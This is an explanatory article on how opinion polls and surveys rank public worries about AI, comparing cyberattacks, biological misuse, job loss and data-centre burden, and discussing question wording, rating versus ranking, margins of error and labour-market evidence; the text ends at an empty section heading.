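# Cyberattacks, biological misuse and the economy: how the public and experts rank the dangers of AI

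## The four worries and how polls rank them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and computer code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision, came into everyday use in the early 2020s, and public unease grew with them. Pew Research Center (2025) found that half of US adults feel more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. People's concerns differ, but four recur in arguments about what governments and companies should deal with first: cyberattacks carried out with AI, biological weapons made with its help, lost jobs, and the strain data centres put on electricity supplies and nearby residents.

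Job loss often ranks first in general polls, and few pollsters ask about biological weapons at all. These polls give little support to the common claim that the public worries most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Much of the disagreement between polls comes from how pollsters ask the question.

### What each worry covers

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which AI does part of the attacker's work, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, or writing a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Biological misuse means using AI to help obtain, make or release a disease agent or toxin in order to harm people. Both count as misuse, which is harm done by people who deliberately use AI as a tool.

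Job loss and data-centre burden can occur without anyone intending harm. Pollsters ask about job loss in two ways, once about the respondent's own job and once about jobs across the country, and the answers differ considerably. Data-centre burden covers the electricity, water and land used by the buildings that run AI, and the noise they make.

The word "infrastructure" applies to two of the four worries. In discussions of cyberattacks, critical infrastructure means the systems that might be attacked, such as power, water, hospitals and banking. Data centres are infrastructure too, but the worry there is about their effects on people nearby. A single poll answer can fit both worries. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% the risk of blackouts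 and 21% job loss. The blackout answer probably reflects a fear that data centres will need more electricity than the grid can supply, but respondents could easily have pictured hackers switching off the grid.

### Rating and ranking

In a rating question, the pollster presents one item at a time and respondents say how worried they are about it, so they can give every item the top score. In a ranking question, respondents have to pick their greatest worry, or their top few, from a list. The table shows an invented example.

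| Invented answers from 100 people | Cyberattacks | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely worried | 20 | 45 |
| Very or somewhat worried | 65 | 25 |
| At least somewhat worried (total) | 85 | 70 |
| Name it as their greatest worry | 15 | 40 |

Of these 100 people, 85 worry about cyberattacks and 70 worry about jobs, so a headline could truthfully say that more people worry about cyberattacks than about jobs. A headline calling jobs the top AI worry would also be true, because 40 people name jobs as their biggest worry, 15 name cyberattacks and 45 name something else. At least 70 of the 85 who worry about cyberattacks therefore worry more about something else. Concern about cyberattacks is more common but milder than concern about jobs. Even without a ranking question, jobs lead by 45 to 20 if the pollster counts only people who are extremely worried.

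Real headlines depend on the same choice of cut-off. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of 1,509 US adults, interviewed between July 30 and August 4, 2025, were concerned. That figure combines those who were extremely (31.8%), very (26.2%) and somewhat concerned (27.2%). Fox News, in its polls of registered voters, counts only the extremely and very concerned. By that rule, Verasight's figure would be 58%.

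Ratings have another weakness, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick described in a 1999 review of survey research. Tired or uninterested respondents can give every item the same reasonable rating, which survey researchers call nondifferentiation. This is more common among less educated respondents and towards the end of a questionnaire. Ratings become as valid as rankings once researchers remove the people who do it. Krosnick thought rankings generally gave better data, though they take longer and respondents enjoy them less.

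Changing the format does not always change the order. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two methods using data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a large US survey, and found that both produced a similar order of valued qualities for the sample as a whole. A reversal like the one in the invented example should appear mainly when many people hold one worry mildly and fewer people hold another strongly.

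The results of a ranking question depend partly on how finely the pollster divides the list and how the options are ordered. In the Politico poll, electricity had two entries, which together drew 53%, and job loss had one. According to Krosnick, people tend to favour the early options when they read a list and the last ones when they hear it. Many pollsters shuffle the order for each respondent, which spreads this bias evenly across the options but doesn't remove it.

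### Open answers, forced choices and importance

An open-ended question asks respondents to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters in both ways which single issue had mattered most to them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% chose the economy when it was one of five listed options, while 35% named it unprompted. Without the list, 43% of respondents gave an answer that was not among the five, compared with 8% of those who saw the list.

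How worries about AI rank can depend on how a poll asks about them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published in September 2025, reports the main reasons given by the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high. The most common was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%), loss of control over AI (17%) and nefarious use, including crime (11%). According to New Space Economy's (2025) account of the same survey, 9% of this group named job loss, or about one in twenty of all adults. Yet job loss came first, at 64%, in a survey of 52,000 Americans by the AI company Anthropic, as The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports. Both surveys can be right, because most people who would agree that AI threatens jobs do not bring it up first when asked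 why AI is risky.

Open-ended questions don't limit people to a pollster's list, but analysts then sort the answers into categories, which can hide specific worries. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults, which analysts then transcribed and categorised. Pew's "nefarious use" category combines forged voices, stolen identities and other crime, so it gives no separate figure for cyberattacks.

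A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two goods, such as safety and speed. Their answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes each option. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and domestic policy lost by 33% to 52%.

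All these formats can miss issue importance, which is how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, interviewers ask Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In the autumn of 2026, 1% named computers or technology, 1% named unemployment or jobs, and 17% named the cost of living. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in March 2026 found a similar but weaker pattern, with 66% extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% for inflation, 81% for healthcare and 73% for unemployment. People can be very worried about AI without ranking it among the most important issues, so a politician who read only the worry figures would misjudge how many votes it changes.

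### A list that settles its own result

A study from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychology research for a general audience, shows how much a poll's ranking depends on which worries it lists. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how researchers compiled 16 concerns about AI from internet searches and their own experience. In October 2025 they showed these one at a time, in random order, to 403 people in the United States, who rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control, then job loss.

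The list included neither cyberattacks on infrastructure nor biological weapons. The nearest items were scams, whose definition mentioned phishing, and "slaughterbots", meaning autonomous weapons, which came sixth. Travis M. names several concerns that the list left out, such as the effects of data centres on local communities, but cyberattacks and biological weapons are not among them. Job loss was therefore the only one of the four worries that could appear in the ranking. The study can't show whether Americans fear scams more than engineered disease, because participants were not asked to compare the two.

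A "something else" box would not have fixed this. Krosnick found in the research on closed questions that people generally choose from the listed answers instead of volunteering their own, even when the best answer is missing.

The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many answers. One general factor accounted for about half of the variation across all 16 items. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, at 0.48 on average, so someone who worried a lot about plagiarism probably worried a lot about superintelligence too. A high score on any one item therefore largely reflects how uneasy that person is about AI in general, and a small gap between two items is weak evidence that the public has singled out one danger over the other. Comparisons between polls are even less reliable, because a more anxious sample will score higher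 on whatever item its pollster included.

It is unclear how much of that general factor reflects real unease. Some of it may come from respondents giving every item the same score (nondifferentiation), which also raises the correlations between items.

The top three concerns scored clearly higher than everything from fifth place down, and concern about AI systems themselves suffering came last by a wide margin. In between, many neighbouring items had overlapping confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true average probably lies. Checking for overlap is a cautious test here because the same people rated every item, so comparing each person's own answers could detect smaller differences. Even so, the ranking of ideological bias (eighth) above plagiarism (ninth) is too uncertain to rely on.

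### Margins, sponsors and what "worried" means

The margin of error is the range of chance error from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 people about AI in June and July 2026. For a purely random sample of that size, the 95% margin on a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,320), or 2.7 percentage points. Pollsters also weight answers so that the sample matches the population, which usually reduces precision. The design effect measures this loss, and Annenberg puts it at 1.67. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives roughly the ±3.48 points that Annenberg published.

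Subgroups have a wider margin of error than the full sample. Annenberg's half-sample of 652 people, for example, has a margin of almost five points. The gap between two answers also has a wider margin than either answer alone. If Politico's 29% for electricity costs and 24% for blackouts had come from a sample like Annenberg's, the margin on that five-point gap would also have been about five points. Electricity costs would very probably still have been the more common answer, but the lead would have been right at the threshold pollsters usually use to treat a difference as more than chance.

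The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for badly worded questions or people who answer in bad faith, whom Pew Research Center blames for serious data problems in some polls. Clearer Thinking recruited its participants through Positly, an online recruitment platform, rather than drawing them at random from the population, so its results are less certain than the calculated intervals suggest.

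Sponsors can also introduce errors that the margin of error doesn't cover. Without falsifying anything, a sponsor can choose the items, the wording and the sample, and publish only the results it likes. AAPOR's *Journalist Guide to Understanding Polls/Surveys*, from the US association of pollsters, tells reporters to find out who paid for a poll and whether the sponsor has a stake in the answer. Rival AI-funded political groups each had polling on a 2026 congressional primary in New York, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* found the results starkly different.

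Wording is the easiest of these to check. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticizes a Blue Rose Research survey in which one policy option included the words "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". ITIF has its own views on AI regulation, but the objection is fair because few people will choose an option described that way. Mentioning a drawback of one option can change a result substantially. In January 2003, support for military action in Iraq fell from 68% to 43% when Pew's question mentioned thousands of possible US casualties. Describing a danger in more detail may have less effect. Clearer Thinking gave half its participants a longer description of each concern, with examples, and their average concern was only 0.14 points higher on the scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

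A sponsor can also influence answers just by being visible. *The presentation of a web survey, nonresponse and measurement error* argues that a survey's description affects how respondents interpret its questions. Respondents who disliked the sponsor were more likely to give the same answer to every item in a grid.

Worrying about a harm is different from expecting it to happen. Likelihood is how probable a harm is, severity is how bad it would be, and worry mixes the two with how close the danger feels. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. In the March Fox News poll, 59% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years and 7% expected the opposite, yet 69% of voters with a job were not worried about losing their own. A biological attack could show the reverse pattern, with few people expecting one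 soon but most agreeing that it would be terrible. Experts who grade severity, as 272 of them did for 24 AI risks, would then have reason to rank it higher than it would rank in a poll about everyday worry.

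## Job loss: first in a survey of 52,000 Americans

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned a much larger poll than the others described so far. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people online between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results the following June as the first Anthropic Public Record. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (relying on AI until people can no longer think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

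The respondents were 16 or older and lived in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or Puerto Rico. YouGov drew a separate sample for each, usually aiming for about 1,000 people. The national margin of error is 0.6 points, so chance can't explain an eight-point lead. But even a sample this large left out people who never go online, and they probably use AI less than most. Respondents who didn't use AI worried more about jobs than daily users did, so including them might have raised the figure for job loss slightly.

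### Crime, terrorism and rogue AI

Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Criminal use of AI came fourth and surveillance fifth. No harm outside the top three worried a majority of respondents. Terrorism ranked below surveillance but above AI "going rogue", or acting beyond human control. According to The Decoder, a rogue AI that destroys civilization came last, at 27%. Terrorism must therefore have scored between 27% and 50%.

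Anthropic's discussion of the results mentions neither cyberattacks nor biological weapons. A respondent who feared hackers would probably have selected criminal use, and one who feared an engineered disease could have selected terrorism. If either danger was a separate option, fewer than half of respondents selected it. The survey is therefore good evidence that more people worry about job loss than about misuse, but poor evidence of which kind of misuse worries them most.

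Respondents to the survey rated their fears without ranking them, so job loss was the most common worry but not necessarily the one most people would put first. They did rank their hopes, choosing their top three from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer.

### A low bar for "worried"

Anthropic counted respondents as worried if they chose "somewhat worried", the second point on the scale, or anything above it. A stricter cut-off would move job loss out of first place only if people held another worry more strongly.

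Counting only the top two points of the scale could quite easily have reordered the top of the list. Cognitive dependency would have overtaken job loss if the people worried about it were more than 1.14 times as likely (64 ÷ 56) to choose one of those two points as the people worried about jobs. For misinformation the ratio is 1.23, and for criminal use, which scored below 50%, it is at least 1.28. Rogue AI, which worried far fewer people, would have needed a ratio of about 2.4 to reach first place.

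It isn't clear which way job loss would have moved. People who expect to lose their salary soon probably worry a great deal. But the question covered job loss in general, and the sample included students and retired people, who could be somewhat worried about the country's jobs without having a job themselves. In Fox News's March poll, most employed voters were not worried about their own job.

The total also included respondents who answered "don't know" or skipped an item, which lowers the score of any harm that people have thought little about. Fewer people have a clear idea of what a terrorist might do with AI than of what losing a job means.

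### An AI company asks about AI

Anthropic has a stake in the answers because it sells software that does office work, but the ranking doesn't make the company look good. Neither does the finding that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use the technology, the lowest score for any institution on the list. Job loss also came first among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state, from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi. The result in one small state could be chance, because the margins of error there reach about nine points, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result in every state.

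Anthropic's interest as the sponsor matters more in how the results are explained. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that experience may help people build skills that protect them, or may show them what AI can't do. It says there are many possible explanations, but the two it offers suit a company that would like people to use AI more. People who are uneasy about AI may also avoid it, and a single survey can't separate that from a calming effect of use. The 6% who used AI daily both at work and at home worried less about every harm on the list, and Anthropic itself says this is probably because of the outlook of early adopters.

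In the same survey, however, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less, and highly educated workers use AI more. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that about half of US workers with graduate degrees used it at work, roughly twice the rate among workers without a college degree.

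Hartley and colleagues, funded by the Emergent Ventures grant programme and the Archbridge Institute, surveyed about 25,100 workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 25% among workers who used AI on the job and 18% among those who didn't, although non-users were asked only in the final round. Among users, working ten more hours a week with AI was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, after the researchers adjusted for broad occupation, age, gender, race and education. Workers with above-median fear were more likely to use AI for programming and less likely to use it for writing.

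The researchers suggest that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do the central part of their job. In a separate study of 81,000 Claude users, Anthropic also found that those whose work AI had sped up the most were more concerned about displacement. Both findings are evidence against the idea that familiarity generally reassures people.

They may still be compatible with the gap between 54% and 70%, because the probability question measures what people expect and Anthropic's measures how worried they are. A programmer who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AI will take her job can be less worried about job loss than a retired neighbour who has never tried a chatbot.

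### More people expect fewer jobs

Expectations of job loss have risen in two long-running series of polls, neither run by an AI company. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between June 22 and 28, 2026. In it, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure.

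| Age group | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

The rise was steepest among adults under 30, who were less pessimistic than middle-aged people in 2024 but have now caught up with them. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on polling with Bentley University, describes a similar change over a single year among adults aged 18 to 29. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years rose from 62% to 75%, and the share expecting it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

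Among adults of all ages, Gallup's figure fell from 75% to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026. That is a rise of six points in one year but only four over the whole period. Pew's two readings were taken two years apart, so they could easily have missed a similar dip.

More people expect losses within ten years than within 20, perhaps partly because Pew offered a "not sure" option. If the people who chose it are excluded, the share of Pew's respondents who expect fewer jobs rises to 83%. The two pollsters also asked different questions, so the eight-point difference is little evidence of when Americans think the losses will come.

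A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026 also found that a majority expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Large majorities said one reason AI companies encourage people to use AI is to replace human workers, and fewer respondents named scientific and medical progress. Many Americans evidently think companies are aiming for job loss, which makes it harder to separate economic change from deliberate harm.

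These three polls show that most Americans expect AI to cause job loss and that this expectation is growing. Respondents weren't asked to compare job loss with other dangers, so only polls that list several dangers can show whether it is the public's greatest fear.

### When political chaos came first

Job loss does not rank first in every survey. In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults in August 2025, 77% were concerned that AI could stir up political chaos, and 71% that it would be "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to the Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Two-thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% worried about the electricity AI needs. The margin of error was about two points, so the six-point gap between political chaos and job loss is probably real.

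The wording of the items may have helped political chaos rank first. Davis (2025), in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, gives that item as "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals". This names a hostile actor as well as a harm, so it could attract people who worry more about China or Russia than about AI. The job item is harder to agree with because it includes the word "permanently". Someone who expects AI to cause heavy but temporary unemployment could reasonably say no to it. The news may also have influenced the answers, since President Trump had posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested a month earlier.

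The closest item to political chaos in the Anthropic survey three months later was misinformation, which finished 12 points behind job loss. The order therefore differs between the two polls, but the two items are rather different. Misinformation covers any false claim, including a fake product review, whereas political chaos is a frightening consequence.

Their results differ even more on loss of control. Davis reports that 67% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were concerned about AI having uncontrollable consequences, while only 27% in the Anthropic survey worried about a rogue AI destroying civilization. Opinion can't have changed that much in three months, but the questions differed. "Uncontrollable consequences" could range from a stock market crash to human extinction, and Ipsos did not tie the concern to the respondent personally. Anthropic's respondents first had to mark the harm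 as one that concerned them personally, which favours dangers that people can easily imagine in their own lives, such as losing a job, over the destruction of civilization.

A Chapman University survey from October 2026 included AI in a much longer list of fears, most of them unrelated to technology. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an economic fear and a computer attack, but it is imperfect because cyberterrorism doesn't have to involve AI, and harm to the economy could mean a financial crash as well as lost jobs. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that cyberattacks are the public's top concern.

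### Jobs in late 2026

When Reuters published its poll, the latest US unemployment rate was 4.2%. By November 2026, after another 16 months of rapid progress in AI, it was 4.0%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The labour force shrank by a million over the year. These totals don't show whether AI contributed to any of this. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire.

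The investment bank Goldman Sachs has a narrower count, of layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It found 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) puts the number of unemployed Americans in November at 6.9 million. Even if none of the 208,000 had found new work, they would make up only 3% of the unemployed and roughly one in 800 people in the labour force.

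Goldman's count could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may blame AI for layoffs because that sounds more forward-looking than admitting a mistake. Another may replace people with software without saying so. The count also misses jobs that employers never advertise because AI already does the work, which would mainly affect people looking for a first job. The AI boom also creates work, and Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, though, because a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician and the building work may not last.

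Call centres are a more specific test, because chatbots can do much of what their staff do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association. Some of the decline in rich countries may therefore reflect work moving abroad. The decline ended more than a decade of growth, but a fall of 5.3% in almost three years is far from a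 collapse.

### Comparing exposed jobs with the rest

National totals mix AI's effects with everything else that happens to an economy, so Hartley and colleagues tried to isolate AI's effects by comparing occupations. Other researchers had used job descriptions to score occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. Hartley and colleagues checked whether high-scoring occupations did worse relative to low-scoring ones after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than before. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without ChatGPT.

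The researchers converted the score into the share of workers likely to use AI. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations (standard error 2.7), and the monthly rate at which workers became unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points (standard error 0.12). Neither result is distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that they can rule out anything close to the mass displacement people fear.

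That conclusion is fair for mass displacement, but the results don't rule out smaller harm. The upper limit for the rise in the unemployment measure is about 0.37 percentage points a month. Since the usual rate is around 1.1%, job losses in the more exposed occupations could have risen by a third without the study detecting it. When the researchers switched to a different exposure score, one Anthropic had built largely from observed AI use, job postings fell by 11%, a statistically significant drop. They distrust that result because struggling companies may adopt AI to cut costs, in which case the trouble came before the AI. That objection is reasonable, but AI could still have contributed to the drop.

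Comparing occupations would also miss a drop in hiring that was equal everywhere, because the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs would stay the same. The job postings end in February 2025 and the employment records in November 2025, so the study doesn't cover the effects of the more capable systems that companies adopted in 2026. An average across an occupation can hide losses in one part of it, and Hartley and colleagues cite several papers that found negative effects among young and entry-level workers.

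### Fears with and without a date

Gallup measures fears about the next ten years, and Pew measures fears about the next 20. Small effects so far are consistent both with AI never taking many jobs and with it taking many in the 2030s, after companies have had time to reorganise their work around it.

Two people can read the same labour-market figures correctly and come away with very different levels of fear, because they disagree about how early job losses would appear. Suppose a woman believes there is a 70% chance that AI will greatly reduce the number of jobs within ten years. She thinks there would be an 80% chance of seeing so little disruption at this stage if heavy losses were coming, and a 95% chance if they weren't. By Bayes' rule, her belief should fall to (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95), or 66%. If she had expected heavy losses to show up early, and so lowered the 80% to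 30%, her belief should fall to 42%.

The 208,000 layoffs and the decline in call centres don't confirm the fear either. Some companies have replaced workers with AI, but Pew and Gallup ask about the total number of jobs, and technology has displaced particular groups of workers before without reducing that total.

Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of US workers with those of staff at Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work. Only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. We can't tell from last year's layoffs which group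 is right about 2030. The staff may know more about where the technology is going, but they also have reasons to believe in their own product.

Short-term fears are easier to check. Hartley and colleagues found that workers, on average, saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. If those guesses were right on average, AI would take about one job in five, or more than 30 million jobs, at a rate of well over a million a month. Goldman's incomplete count is 5,000 a month. For workers who answered in March 2026, the two years end in March 2028, and unless losses accelerate enormously before then, their average guess will prove far too high. Opinions also varied widely: 53% of workers who don't use AI put their own risk below 5%, while 10% of those who do put theirs above 50%. Hartley and colleagues say their data can't show whether workers have misread their experience with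 AI or have correctly foreseen losses that haven't arrived yet.

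## Polls that ask about cyberattacks and national security

Anthropic published no separate figure for cyberattacks, but other pollsters have asked about them directly. Their results are the best evidence that the public worries most about security dangers. The most useful results come from Verasight, which asked two samples of about 1,500 US adults the same question about a series of AI worries between late July and early September 2025.

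The first survey, which produced the 85% for cyberattacks, found that the same share of respondents worried about people losing oversight of AI (Verasight, *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*). The second survey, five weeks later, found that 86% worried about misinformation (Verasight, *What worries people about AI*, 2026) and 82% about job loss (Verasight, *How people see AI skills and job risk*, 2026).

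Some worries scored much lower. The first survey also covered the sourcing of training data (Verasight's *People worry about ethics in AI training data*) and machines taking over (Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*). The lowest score in the table comes from Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*.

| Worry about AI | Survey (2025) | Extremely concerned | Extremely or very concerned | At least somewhat concerned |
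|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | September | 32.6% | 58.1% | 85.7% |
| Loss of human oversight | July–August | 31.1% | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Cyberattacks | July–August | 31.8% | 58.0% | 85.2% |
| Job loss | September | 26.2% | 52.3% | 82.3% |
| Ethics of training data | July–August | 25.2% | 48.4% | 77.4% |
| AI dominating humans | July–August | 21.1% | 41.1% | 69.4% |
| Foreign nations winning the AI race | July–August | 16.3% | 32.6% | 59.5% |

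Cyberattacks share first place with misinformation and loss of oversight, because gaps of half a point are too small to be meaningful in samples of this size. Counting everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, cyberattacks lead job loss by 2.9 points, slightly less than the margin of error of about 3.3 points for comparing these two samples. Counting only people who were extremely or very concerned, the lead grows to 5.7 points and the margin to about 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The stricter cut-off favours cyberattacks, which may be surprising because job loss threatens people's own income.

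The answer scale inflates all of these totals. It has three options for degrees of concern but only one for no concern, "not at all concerned", so someone who rarely thinks about AI cyberattacks may well choose "somewhat". In September, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about AI misinformation, but only 50% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, and 17% agreed strongly.

Respondents could also say that a topic was unfamiliar, as 6% did for cyberattacks and 4% for job loss. Excluding them raises the totals to 91% and 85%. Verasight paid for the surveys itself and has no obvious stake in which worry ranks first. But it used rating questions, which can't show how many people would name cyberattacks as their greatest fear.

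### What voters want the government to deal with

National security came first in a poll that asked voters which AI issues they wanted the administration to address. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, commissioned the poll. Morning Consult surveyed more than 2,000 registered voters from February 13 to 15, with a margin of error of two points, according to ARI's announcement (MacKenzie's *Poll*). The announcement gives no year, but it discusses the Trump administration's record on AI chips and stolen models, so the poll must date from 2025 or 2026.

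The announcement also omits the exact question, the other issues on the list and the size of national security's lead. These details could change what the result means. If the poll listed job loss, wages and inequality separately, voters worried about the economy would have been divided among them, while voters worried about hackers, bioweapons, stolen technology or competition with China could all have chosen "national security".

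Verasight's results suggest that people feel very differently about the things this phrase covers. 85% of respondents were concerned about AI cyberattacks, but only 60% were concerned about another country winning the AI race, and 30% weren't concerned about that at all. Doug Calidas, who runs government affairs at ARI, cited the poll when he called on Congress to do more against "bio, chemical, and other AI national security risks", but voters who chose national security may have been thinking of Chinese spies.

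ARI also asked what the government should prioritize, which may differ from what people fear most. A translator who worries most about losing her work to AI could still say national security should be the administration's top priority, because she can retrain but can't defend the country's power grid herself.

### Expecting an attack from abroad

In the same ARI poll, 76% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. Gallup found a higher figure in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to help the United States compete with China in technology. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 87% of Americans thought foreign governments were very likely (43%) or somewhat likely (44%) to attack the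 country with AI within 20 years.

The two results look slightly odd together, because anyone who expects an AI attack by a foreign government should also expect foreign actors to do harm with AI. The 20-year period probably explains part of the difference, since a single attack at any time before the mid-2040s would count. Gallup's result also doesn't show how serious an attack respondents had in mind, which may have ranged from a few thousand fake social-media accounts to a national blackout.

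In the Gallup survey, 87% of respondents expected an attack, but 41% thought AI would make national security risks worse and 37% thought it would make them better. At least 24% must therefore have expected both an attack and an improvement in security. They may think AI will help defenders more than attackers, or that the United States will have the better AI.

The survey's 2026 successor polled 3,152 adults in June. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that optimism about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs had declined over the year. In 2025, more people had expected AI to improve the economy than to damage it. Gallup's overview describes growing pessimism about the economy but gives no new figure for foreign attacks.

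Cybersecurity also ranked first among AI risks in international surveys by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. These surveys are useful because most of the other evidence is American, but "cybersecurity" is a broad term. It can cover both an attack by a foreign government and a hospital losing patient records that a doctor typed into a chatbot. People who worry about lost records may want stricter privacy rules without particularly fearing hackers who use AI.

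"Security" can also be ambiguous in academic research. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, including 29 on security. They found that people tend to be more sceptical of AI when it seems to threaten their rights, as it can in policing and surveillance, where the fear is of how their own government will use it. The evidence is geographically uneven, with 28% of the studies concerning the United States, compared with 8% for China and 6% for India.

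### Lists without hackers or pathogens

Pollsters could find out whether cyberattacks or biological misuse worries people more by putting both on one list. Two groups that campaign on AI safety had good opportunities to do this.

The Future of Life Institute, which opposes building superintelligent AI until it is safe, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists the risks respondents considered, six for "Expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals, and six for "Superhuman AI". Neither list included cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many of the risks involved humans losing control, although Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much greater worry about people using AI to harm others than about losing control.

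The risks on the lists scored almost the same. For Expert-level AI, 64% thought the possibility of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop it, 61% said the same of mass unemployment, and the lowest-scoring risk got 59%. Each figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the order of the risks is mostly uninformative.

The answer options may also have confused people. Respondents had to say whether each risk was a good or a bad reason not to develop the technology. For Superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build it, while 23% called it a bad one. A few of those 23% may be firm optimists about the technology, but others probably chose "very bad" because they thought extinction itself would be very bad.

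The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines*, from a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, names both cyberattacks and bioweapons as examples in questions about policy. The institute is a think tank that favours tighter regulation. In one question, it explained that government tests of AI models would check whether the models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". It then gave the arguments of supporters and critics, and 59% of respondents supported the tests, while 23% opposed them.

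Cyberattacks appear in the poll only alongside bioweapons, so a voter who fears engineered diseases but not hackers gives the same answer as a voter with the opposite priorities. The poll shows broad support for testing AI models, but not how voters rank the dangers that the tests would look for.

### Naming a danger, naming an enemy

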